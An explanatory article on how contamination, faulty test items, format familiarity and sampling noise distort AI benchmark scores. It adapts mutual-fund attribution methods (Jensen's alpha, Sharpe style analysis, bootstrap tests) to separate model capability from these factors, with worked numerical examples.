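# Separating capability from hidden factors in AI evaluation scores

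## What can an evaluation score contain besides capability?

Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence compare models largely by their scores on tests. The usual test for a language model is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is most often the share of items the model gets right, so a model that solves 350 of 500 programming tasks scores 70%. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

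People read the score on those 500 tasks as a sign of something wider, such as skill at programming or a disposition to refuse dangerous requests. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, meaning something that a test is intended to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Many other things also affect the score. Large models tend to do better on most tests, some models have practiced the format or seen the answers in training, and some are lucky. Investment researchers face a similar problem with fund returns, which combine a manager's skill with market movements, and they have methods for separating the two. Applying those methods to AI requires some vocabulary and a little statistics.

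The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks or individual test items as columns, and scores in the cells. The matrix below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Mean | 60 | 65 | 60 |

### Two models with the same coding score

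Two models, A and B, might both score 70 on coding while A scores 20 points higher in mathematics and 10 higher in science. They may be equally good programmers, but one would expect a model that is stronger overall to lead in coding too. A's coding score may reflect general ability without special knowledge of programming, while B may be weaker overall but particularly good at code. They may also have solved different tasks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) makes this point about safety tests, where models with equal totals can differ sharply on a specific behaviour.

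One less flattering explanation for B's score is familiarity with the format. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that many language models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list, and so gain on every item whose right answer is in one of those positions.

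A model may also score higher because its training data contained test items or their answers, which researchers call contamination. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model passes an item if its code change satisfies a set of hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce what they had memorized about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or verbatim details of the task text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered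 the parameter from the software's release history.

Faulty items also distort scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and found material defects in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. Failure is therefore poor evidence of weak programming on about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken too. By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit's two counts put the broken share at 27.4% and 34.1%. Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must have earned at least 8 of its 80 points on broken ones by the lower count, or at least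 14 by the higher. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

A score also contains luck. If the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, a 70% score has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. With 100 tasks it is 4.6 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. Luck also affects a score when a model answers the same question differently on different tries. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to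 any single question varied less between tries on the task about simple tables than on the one about logical fallacies.

Adding more items and repetitions reduces the part of a score that is due to luck, but it doesn't correct for leaked answers. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site, on which the top-scoring models are exactly those that trained on the site. The rankings would barely change from one run to the next, even though they measure memory rather than coding ability.

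### Predicting one score from another

A first step towards sorting out these influences is to ask how well one column of the score matrix predicts another. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, and Σ is a sum over models. For mathematics and coding in the table, r is 600 / √(800 × 600), or 0.87.

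Regression finds the straight line that predicts one score from the other with the smallest total of squared errors:

predicted y = ȳ + slope × (x − x̄), where slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The slope here is 600 / 800, so each extra point in mathematics goes with three quarters of a point in coding. The line predicts coding scores of 75 for A, 60 for B and 45 for C. What the prediction misses is the residual:

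residual = actual score − predicted score

The residuals are −5 for A, +10 for B and −5 for C. The share of the variation in coding scores that the line accounts for goes by the name of variance explained, or R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(residual²) / Σ(y − ȳ)²

This comes to 1 − 150 / 600, or 0.75. The word "explained" can mislead, because a high R² shows that one score predicts another but not what causes either. A high value also means little in a table this small, since two columns of unrelated numbers for three models would give an R² of 0.5 on average.

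Even so, A and B are no longer tied. A's coding score is 5 points lower than its mathematics score predicts, and B's is 10 points higher. B's extra 10 points could come from coding skill, luck, or the effect of something nobody measured, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

### The factor model

A mathematics score is a crude stand-in for general ability, because it has leaks, quirks and luck of its own. A factor model draws on all the columns together. A factor is a variable that influences many scores at once. Some factors are observable, such as the length of a model's answers; others are latent, which means that researchers infer them from the pattern of the scores. The model splits the score of model m on benchmark b as follows:

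score(m, b) = mean(b) + Σₖ [loading(b, k) × position(m, k)] + residual(m, b)

The first term is the benchmark's average over all models, and the sum runs over the factors, indexed by k. A loading is how strongly the benchmark's scores respond to a factor, and a position is where the model stands on that factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) writes the same idea for a whole leaderboard as B = LF + E, where B is the matrix of scores, L the loadings, F the positions, and E the errors. This version leaves out the averages.

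Suppose that one factor, general ability, runs through the table, and that A stands at +1 on it, B at 0 and C at −1. Loadings of 20 for mathematics and 10 for science then reproduce those two columns exactly. Coding has a loading of 15, and the two equal scores come apart:

A: 70 = 60 + 15 × 1 − 5

B: 70 = 60 + 15 × 0 + 10

The analyst, not the equation, supplies the label "general ability", and Kearns warns that the dominant factor in leaderboard data may be a proxy for model size. The number of factors a real leaderboard needs also has to be determined from the data. How an influence appears in the equation depends on how many models and benchmarks it affects. If the answers to one benchmark leak to one model, the benefit becomes part of that model's residual, as would any real talent for coding. A leak that helped every model equally would be absorbed into the benchmark's mean. If some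 developers trained on the answers to many benchmarks, the result could look like a factor.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct, the quality a test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to it. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or too broad, so that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. The second problem, called construct-irrelevant variance, can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. It can also raise them, as when the format contains clues or a test-taker already knows the passage in a reading exercise. In AI tests, awkward output formats can likewise lower scores, and leaked answers can raise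 them.

Correlations between tests offer a partial check. As Kearns explains, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a geography quiz. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

Benchmark makers have mostly not done this kind of work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in its definition, tasks, scoring or claims. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 21% required specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. Only 53% came with evidence that the test measured what its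 makers said it did, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The exact percentages may be off, because most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people coded the same paper their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also ends in 2024 and can miss tests that companies publish without peer review. Still, 16% is so low that the true figure could be acceptable only if the coding errors were very large.

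Bean and colleagues suggest separately measuring skills that a test requires but is not meant to assess. If it requires background knowledge, evaluators can first check whether the model has that knowledge, then adjust the score. If it requires a strict format, they can test formatting by itself and allow retries. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems whose creators attribute the difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also need arithmetic, which the creators handled by giving their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let any model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that differences between test set-ups do not affect the results. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are less sure that it is a valid test of logical reasoning.

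### Which factors to remove

That split verdict on a single test shows why an evaluator cannot just remove every factor except the skill in the benchmark's name. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He observed that skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", which American teaching standards define to include communication. Heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge, but they are appropriate if the purpose is to predict performance in a job that needs both reading and knowledge.

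Salaudeen and colleagues apply the argument to AI. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Because the same score supports one claim better than the other, validity has to be judged for each claim.

The same holds for each term of the factor equation. Whether a factor is part of the claim someone wants to make depends only on what that claim is.

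| Claim based on the coding score | General ability | Coding-specific skill | Familiarity with the format | Leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do programming work | part of the claim | part of the claim | foreign, unless the work has the same format | foreign |
| The model is better at coding than its general ability predicts | foreign | the claim itself | foreign | foreign |
| The model is capable in general | the claim itself | foreign | foreign | foreign |

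General ability is a hidden factor in one of the first two rows and part of the capability being measured in the other. A company that wants a programming assistant has no reason to subtract general ability, because it is paying for an able model. In the last row, even real coding skill is a hidden factor.

Leaked answers are harder to separate from capability than they seem. OpenAI counted GPT-5.2's memory of the release history as a sign of contamination, which it is if the score is meant to show that the model can work out a fix from the task description. But knowing the release history is also useful to a programmer who maintains that software. Contamination doesn't make a score meaningless, either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found contamination in the open model Olmo 3 and concludes that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

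The claim can also be about how a model ranks against others or about its absolute level of capability. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the scores of 47 public models on original test items and on paraphrases of them. Contamination raised absolute scores by similar amounts for most models, so it seldom changed their order. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better could often ignore this inflation, but estimating how many tasks a model can solve unaided would require removing it. However, that audit used general tests such as GSM8K, and a few models did change places, so the result gives little assurance to anyone choosing between two models on a coding benchmark.

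## How does fund performance attribution separate skill from exposure?

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and pays a manager to choose what to buy. Most investors could instead invest cheaply in index funds, which hold all the stocks or bonds in a published index. A manager is therefore skilled only if the fund earns more than index funds with similar ups and downs would have earned. To measure skill, analysts remove the part of the fund's return that investors could have earned without the manager. That part is called exposure, and only the remaining return can be due to skill.

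Cochrane and Moskowitz give two simple examples of exposure in *Luck versus Skill*. A fund can raise its average return by borrowing to buy more stocks, or by choosing stocks that swing more widely than the market. Neither requires special information, since investors can borrow and buy an index themselves.

### Alpha as a regression intercept

In 1968 the economist Michael Jensen published a measure of performance that allows for such exposure. Jensen's alpha comes from a regression like the one that predicted coding scores from mathematics scores, except that the data points are the months of a single fund's history:

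fund return − bill return = α + b × (market return − bill return) + e

The bill return is the interest on short-term US government debt, which stands in for a riskless investment. The slope b is the fund's exposure to the market, and e is the residual for the month. The residuals average zero over the sample, so the intercept, α, is the average return that the exposure does not predict.

Fama and French (2010) report in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that the US stock market beat Treasury bills by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month between 1984 and 2006. A fund with a market slope of 1.2 would on average have beaten bills by 0.77 points a month with no skill. If it actually beat them by 0.80 points, it beat the market by 0.16 points a month, but its alpha, the part of its return not explained by market exposure, was only 0.03 points.

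Alpha is usually a noisy estimate, so researchers divide it by its standard error to get a t-statistic. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 would be unlikely by chance if the analyst looked at only one fund.

Later models add more exposures. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French introduced a three-factor model in 1993 that uses the market, company size and "value", meaning a low share price relative to the company's accounting worth. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) added momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well for a while. The size, value and momentum factors are each the return on one group of stocks minus the return on another.

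| Factor | How to compute its return | Monthly average, 1984–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Market | all US stocks minus bills | 0.64% |
| Size | small companies minus large ones | 0.03% |
| Value | the 30% of stocks cheapest relative to accounting worth minus the 30% dearest | 0.40% |
| Momentum | the 30% of stocks with the best recent returns minus the 30% with the worst | 0.79% |

The regression then has four slopes, but alpha is still the intercept:

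fund return − bill return = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + e

To see how much the extra factors help, Carhart applied the models to 27 portfolios whose stocks are chosen by mechanical rules, not by a manager. A good model should therefore leave them with alphas, or unexplained returns, close to zero. The typical unexplained return was 0.35% a month with the market factor alone, 0.31% with three factors and 0.14% with four.

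Economists disagree about whether small, cheap or rising stocks have earned more as a reward for risk or because investors misprice them. Fama and French take no side. To judge a manager, they treat the factors as passive benchmarks that capture patterns in returns.

Alpha is also zero-sum before costs, because all investors together own the whole market. In Fama and French's data, the money in actively managed US stock funds had a combined alpha between −0.18% and 0.13% a year before fees, depending on the model. After fees it was between −0.81% and −1.13%. As a group, the funds therefore roughly matched the market before fees and trailed it by about what they charged. Some managers could still have been good if others did badly enough to offset their gains.

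### Sharpe's style analysis

Three of the four factors involve short positions, which are bets that a stock will fall, and most mutual funds don't make such bets. *Asset Allocation* (Sharpe, 1992) instead compares each fund with a mix of indexes it could have held. The twelve indexes cover Treasury bills, two maturities of government bonds, corporate bonds, mortgage securities, foreign bonds, European stocks, Japanese stocks, and four groups of US stocks (large value, large growth, medium-sized and small). An investor could track any of them cheaply.

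The method needs only the monthly returns of the fund and the indexes. It looks for the weights w that make a fixed mix follow the fund most closely:

fund return = [w₁ × index₁ + … + w₁₂ × index₁₂] + e

Sharpe calls the part in brackets the return due to style and the remainder the return due to selection. Analyzing returns can reveal differences in exposure that a fund's name and prospectus don't show. Ben Dor and Jagannathan (2002), in *Understanding Mutual Fund and Hedge Fund Styles Using Return Based Style Analysis*, compared several funds that called themselves "Growth and Income" and described nearly the same strategy. Putnam's fund behaved as if it had over 90% in large value stocks, and Goldman Sachs's as if it had less than half that. Vanguard's had about equal exposure to large value and large growth stocks.

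An ordinary regression can estimate the weights, but they may make no sense. Sharpe fitted one to 60 months of returns on Vanguard's Trustees' Commingled U.S. Portfolio, a fund that bought common stocks and took no short positions. The estimated weights were 110% on large value stocks, 46% on small stocks, −42% on medium-sized stocks and −70% on intermediate government bonds, with smaller weights elsewhere. R-squared was 95.2%. When indexes move together, a regression can fit noise slightly better by giving one index a large positive weight and another a large negative weight.

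Sharpe therefore requires the weights to sum to 100% and each weight to lie between 0 and 100%. The first constraint alone barely changed the Trustees' weights, apart from a larger weight on bills. With both constraints, the weights were about 70% large value stocks and 30% small stocks. R-squared fell to 92.2%, but Sharpe accepts the poorer fit because realistic weights are more likely to remain accurate on new data.

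Within those limits, the method chooses the weights that minimise the variance of the monthly difference between the fund and the mix. Suppose a fund holds a 70/30 mix and earns an extra 0.5% every month. Its difference from that mix never varies, so the method finds the right weights and attributes the 0.5% to selection. Minimising the average squared difference would work less well, because it equals the variance plus the square of the average difference. The weights would shift towards whichever indexes had done best, and the method would attribute part of the manager's 0.5% to style.

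Judging a fund on the same months that set its weights would be unfair. For each month, Sharpe therefore estimates the fund's style from the previous 60 months, computes what that mix earned in the new month, and subtracts this from the fund's return. The difference is the fund's selection return. An investor could have identified and bought this benchmark mix in advance. Sharpe did this for the Trustees' fund and for Fidelity's Magellan Fund, a very popular stock fund, over the 48 months from January 1986 to December 1989.

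| Fund and benchmark | Average difference per month | Standard deviation | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees' minus S&P 500 | −0.20% | 2.13% | −0.65 |
| Trustees' minus its own style | −0.06% | 1.69% | −0.25 |
| Magellan minus S&P 500 | 0.18% | 1.48% | 0.84 |
| Magellan minus its own style | 0.57% | 1.05% | 3.76 |

The Trustees' fund trailed the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. About two thirds of the shortfall came from the fund's style, mainly its small stocks, which did badly in those years. Investors could have known about that tilt when they bought the fund, so Sharpe holds them responsible for the tilt's results, good or bad.

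Magellan's small lead over the S&P 500 could easily be luck. Its style mix trailed the S&P 500 by 0.39% a month, so the fund beat its mix by 0.57% a month. Using the mix as the benchmark also removed some noise, which lowered the standard deviation to 1.05%. The t-statistic is 0.57 / (1.05 / √48), or 3.76. With the standard deviation measured against the S&P 500, it would have been 2.67.

Style adjustment can also shrink a fund's lead. The Vanguard Windsor Fund beat the S&P 500 by an average of 0.076% a month between 1988 and 2001, but Ben Dor and Jagannathan found that it beat its style benchmark by only 0.027%, which was not statistically significant.

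Magellan's result may overstate skill for two reasons. During the 1980s the fund grew to about $14 billion and moved from small stocks into large growth stocks. A style estimate based on the previous 60 months would lag behind this move, so the benchmark would hold too many small stocks in years when they did badly, which may have made it too easy to beat. Sharpe's definition of selection also includes gains from moving between types of stock, but the fund may have moved because it had grown too big for small companies, not because its manager foresaw their decline.

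The other reason for caution is that Magellan was already famous. In the same article, the estimated average tracking differences for 636 funds had a mean of −0.074% a month. If none of those funds had an expected advantage over its style, and their monthly differences were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one reaching a t-statistic of 3.76 over 48 months would still be about one in seven. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for Magellan's result, but much less unlikely than the t-statistic alone suggests.

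### Does good performance last?

One test of skill is whether one year's winners win again the next, because luck should not persist. In *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* (1990), Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser found that among growth funds between 1974 and 1987, those with a high Jensen's alpha in one year continued to do well the following year, and poor funds continued to do badly.

Carhart re-examined the effect with 1,892 US stock funds from 1962 to 1993. The data included the third or so that had closed by the end, because leaving them out would have overstated the industry's performance. At the start of each year, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return over the past year and tracked each group for the next twelve months. The top group went on to beat the bottom group by 0.67 percentage points a month.

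Jensen's alpha did not reduce this gap, because both groups had nearly the same exposure to the market. Past winners had an alpha of about 0.22% a month and past losers −0.45%, a gap of 0.67 percentage points. The four-factor model reduced the gap to 0.28 points, and momentum alone accounted for 0.31 points of the reduction. The difference between the worst group and the next-worst made up 0.20 of the remaining 0.28 points, and the worst group's higher expenses accounted for some of that difference.

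Carhart concludes that some winning funds just happened to hold more of the previous year's best stocks, which then kept rising. Funds that appeared to have deliberately followed momentum did worse than others after costs. The winning managers' apparent skill was therefore largely exposure to momentum, and that exposure was often accidental.

Even the weaker persistence in Carhart's data may have since disappeared. Choi and Zhao repeated the analysis for 1994 to 2018 and found no significant persistence.

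A failure to find persistence doesn't prove that skill is absent, though. Fama and French point out that ranking funds on one year of returns mostly ranks them on noise. Skilled managers would be scattered through all ten groups, and the groups would perform alike.

### Comparing funds with a world without alpha

Another approach uses each fund's whole history and asks how many excellent records luck alone would produce. The usual tool is the bootstrap, a way of simulating luck by drawing repeatedly from the data themselves. Fama and French's version works as follows:

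1. Estimate each fund's alpha and subtract it from all of the fund's monthly returns. The fund keeps its exposures and its volatility, but its alpha is now exactly zero.
2. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 months in the sample, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund.
3. Estimate every fund's alpha and t-statistic again. Any alpha that appears is luck.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and compare the simulated spread of t-statistics with the real one.

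The meaning of "zero alpha" depends on whether returns are measured before or after fees. Zero alpha after fees means that every manager has just enough skill to cover all costs. Before fees, managers need only enough skill to cover trading costs and a few other costs not included in fees. Fama and French's three-factor results for 3,156 funds were as follows.

| Position among funds | t-statistic in the zero-alpha world | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
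|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds did worse at almost every percentile than simulated funds whose managers had only luck. A real fund around the 90th percentile beat its benchmark by more than 3.3% a year, enough for most people to call its manager highly skilled. Yet in about nine out of ten simulations, the fund at the same percentile did even better. Only about the top 3% of real funds matched the simulations, and they no longer did once momentum was added to the model.

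Before fees, the actual t-statistics were more spread out at both ends than luck alone would make them, so some managers added value and others destroyed it. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The typical standard error of one fund's estimated alpha was 3.4% a year. If true alphas and estimation errors are both roughly normal, real differences make up only 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12%, of the variance in estimated alphas. The best guess for a fund with an estimated alpha of 5% would then be a true alpha of about 0.6%.

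The bootstrap can show that some managers have skill without identifying which ones. The top 3% of funds included both good managers and bad managers who had been very lucky, and the group's combined alpha after fees was close to zero.

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, had already used a bootstrap and reached a more favorable conclusion, that a sizable minority of managers more than cover their costs. The 2005 working-paper version covered 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine of them should have had an alpha above 10% a year, but 29 did.

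To simulate luck, Kosowski and colleagues shuffled each fund's residuals separately, whereas Fama and French drew the same months for all funds. This matters because many funds own the same stocks and are lucky or unlucky together. In some of Fama and French's simulated histories, many funds do well at once, so a large number of high alphas is less surprising. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods and found that Fama and French's gives wider confidence intervals because it preserves the correlation between funds.

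Kosowski and colleagues reported that the real 95th percentile exceeded the simulated one in more than 99% of runs. When Fama and French drew common months for the same period and kind of sample, the figure fell to 82%. It fell to 68% when they included funds with short histories, and to 24% when they also changed the period to 1984–2006. The change of period therefore lowered the figure more than the change of method did. Fama and French suggest that the earlier decades may have had a higher proportion of skilled managers, or worse data.

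Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested two methods for detecting skill in fund returns. They took real returns, set the funds' alphas to chosen values, deleted some months to imitate funds with short lives, and checked whether each method gave the right answer. Both did badly. In samples based on 186 funds from 1984 to 1988, the method of Kosowski and colleagues should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time when no fund had skill, but it did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the percentile.

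Fama and French's method had the opposite fault and usually missed real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds a substantial true alpha and set the threshold so that false alarms should occur 10% of the time. The method detected that some fund had skill in at most 15% of cases, hardly better than declaring skill at random 10% of the time. Funds with short histories cause the problem. A fund with 23 months of returns may contribute only 11 of them to a simulated history, and so few months can produce enormous t-statistics by chance. These inflate the top percentiles of the simulated results, so funds with real skill look ordinary by comparison.

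Harvey and Liu propose keeping the common months but leaving out short-lived funds or implausible t-statistics. The evidence for skill then falls between the two earlier results. The error rates above come from five-year samples and may differ in longer ones, but they are bad enough that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic result should rely on its original bootstrap alone.

### When the model lacks a factor

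All these simulations guard against luck, but they take the list of factors as given. If a fund has an exposure that the model omits, the average return from that exposure can turn up as alpha:

estimated α ≈ true α + omitted exposure × (the omitted factor's average return that the included factors cannot mimic)

In Carhart's data for 1963 to 1993, momentum earned an average of 0.82% a month and had a correlation of 0.01 with the market, so the market factor could account for almost none of that return. A fund with no skill and a momentum exposure of 0.3 would show a Jensen's alpha of about 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. More data would only shrink the standard error and make the false alpha look more significant.

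A persistence test can fail for the same reason. If a fund's exposure lasts, its false alpha will too, and Carhart concedes that using the same model to rank funds and then judge them carries this risk. The bootstrap has the same weakness. When Fama and French repeated theirs with the market as the only factor, they found what looked like strong evidence that some managers could more than cover their costs. Most of that apparent skill disappeared when they added size and value to the model, using the same funds and procedure.

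Adding factors to a model can exclude returns from alpha that investors would pay for. One of Sharpe's requirements for a benchmark is that the investor could have bought it. Fama and French noted in 2010 that no passive momentum funds yet existed, and earlier research estimated that the strategy had significant trading costs. A manager who delivered momentum returns at low cost would have provided something investors couldn't easily get elsewhere, but four-factor alpha would have excluded those returns. The adjustment is appropriate for testing whether a manager can pick stocks beyond a known pattern, but it is too harsh if the question is whether the fund was worth its fee.

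Style analysis has a related problem, because its results depend on the choice of indexes. Ben Dor and Jagannathan analysed the Putnam Utilities Growth and Income fund, which mostly held utility stocks, with a standard set of twelve indexes. None of the twelve represented utilities separately, and about 33% of the variance in the fund's returns remained unexplained. Adding indexes for utilities, communications and energy companies reduced the unexplained share to about 7%. With only the original twelve, the effect of holding utility stocks might have been mistaken for bold choices by the manager.

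Omitting an index matters less when a mix of the others can reproduce its returns. The twelve indexes included none for convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares, but a mix of stocks, bonds and bills explained 86% of the variance in a Fidelity convertible fund's returns. Adding every available index is also risky. When indexes overlap, the weights can jump from one to another, and a longer list requires a longer history, during which the manager may change style. Ben Dor and Jagannathan recommend checking a low R-squared against other evidence. A truly active manager will usually trade often and charge high fees. If a fund seldom trades but its estimated style is unstable, the indexes may be the wrong ones.

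### Two abilities inside alpha

Even when they include the right factors, the usual models assume that the same exposure earns every fund the same return. A fund with a market slope of 1 should earn the market's full return over Treasury bills, and any shortfall lowers its alpha. Oh and Patton (2026), in *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that earning this return is itself a skill, because managers differ in how well they handle trading costs and similar obstacles.

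They compared the rewards for exposure in 199 stock portfolios that exist only on paper with the rewards that 4,853 US funds actually earned between 1999 and 2023. One unit of market exposure paid 8.8% a year on paper but only 6.9% in the funds. The estimated shortfalls for value and momentum were of similar size, though less certain. Oh and Patton therefore write a fund's expected return as

expected fund return − bill return = ψ + β × (λ + η)

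Here β is the fund's exposure, λ the reward on paper, and η the amount by which the fund's actual reward differs from it, which is usually negative. They call ψ "skill" and β × η "efficiency". With several factors, efficiency is the sum of these products. The ordinary alpha is then

α = ψ + β × η

Suppose a fund has a market exposure of 1, no other exposures and an alpha of −0.9% a year. If its shortfall in collecting the market's return is the average 1.9%, its skill is +1.0%. The manager adds value through choices unrelated to the market, but the shortfall is larger, so alpha alone would suggest a poor manager.

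The returns of one fund cannot separate ψ from β × η, because raising one by a point and lowering the other by a point leaves the fund's expected return unchanged. Oh and Patton therefore compare funds with one another. Within a group of similar funds, they look at how average returns rise with exposure. The slope estimates the reward the group actually earns, λ + η, and the intercept estimates the group's skill. They form groups by traits such as fund size, or let a machine-learning method choose them. The split is only as good as the assumption that funds in a group are equally efficient.

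Efficiency was more persistent than skill. A fund with an extra point of efficiency in one year had on average 0.13 points extra in the next, compared with 0.05 for skill and 0.10 for total alpha. Oh and Patton take this as a sign that efficiency is a more fundamental property of a fund, while skill depends more on luck. But the method may exaggerate the contrast. It calculates efficiency from exposures and group traits, which tend to change slowly, and defines skill as the rest of alpha, so most of the noise in a fund's returns is counted as skill. The split also adds little to forecasts. Last year's alpha explained 1.1% of the variation in the next year's, and its two components together explained 1.3%.

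## How do the fund methods translate to AI evaluation scores?

The factor model for benchmark scores adds together the benchmark's mean, loading times position for each factor, and a residual. A fund's return breaks down in nearly the same way:

return(fund, month) = Σₖ [exposure(fund, k) × factor return(month, k)] + selection return(fund, month)

In the translation, models take the place of funds and benchmarks take the place of months. A model's position on a factor corresponds to a fund's exposure, since it stays the same across benchmarks as the exposure does across months. A benchmark's loading on a factor corresponds to the factor's return in a given month, which is the same for every fund but changes from month to month.

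| Fund analysis | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Fund | Model |
| Month | Benchmark |
| Fund's exposure to a factor | Model's position on a factor |
| Factor's return that month | Benchmark's loading on the factor |
| Selection return in one month | Residual on one benchmark |
| Alpha | An advantage on all benchmarks that the factors do not predict |

Finance writers often use "loading" for a fund's exposure, but here it always belongs to the benchmark.

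### The logit scale

A score has to lie between 0 and 100%, but a straight line can easily predict 104%. Models also bunch together near the top of easy benchmarks and near the bottom of hard ones, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out, and there even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Analysts therefore convert scores to a scale that stretches both ends:

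logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the score as a fraction. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on this scale and removes a fifth of the model's failures. Going from 85% to 95% is also a gain of 10 points, but it adds 1.21 and removes two thirds of the failures.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this scale to compare 179 models across 38 benchmarks:

logit(score) = slope(benchmark) × [capability(model) − difficulty(benchmark)]

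This is a single-factor model. Capability is the AI model's position on the factor, and the slope is the benchmark's loading on it. An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so analysts first move them slightly inwards. On multiple-choice tests, they may also need to correct for guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options scores about 25%.

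The choice of scale seems to matter less than one might expect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried seven scales with twelve prediction methods, and their preferred method had a typical error of 4.63 points with logits and 4.66 with ranks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that logits did not help choose a small set of benchmarks to represent the rest. The main advantage of logits is that predictions always stay within the range of possible scores.

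### Leaving out the judged benchmark

Sharpe estimated a fund's style from earlier months so that the month being judged could not affect the standard it was compared with. AI analysts can instead leave out the benchmark they want to judge and estimate the model's position from its other scores.

Suppose an analyst scores a model on five benchmarks that load equally on one factor, and estimates the model's position on that factor from its average lead over other models. The model is average on four benchmarks and 10 points above average in coding. If the analyst includes coding in the average, the predicted lead is 2 points, so the coding residual is 8 points and the model appears 2 points weaker than predicted on each of the other four. If the analyst leaves coding out, the predicted lead is zero and the coding residual is 10 points.

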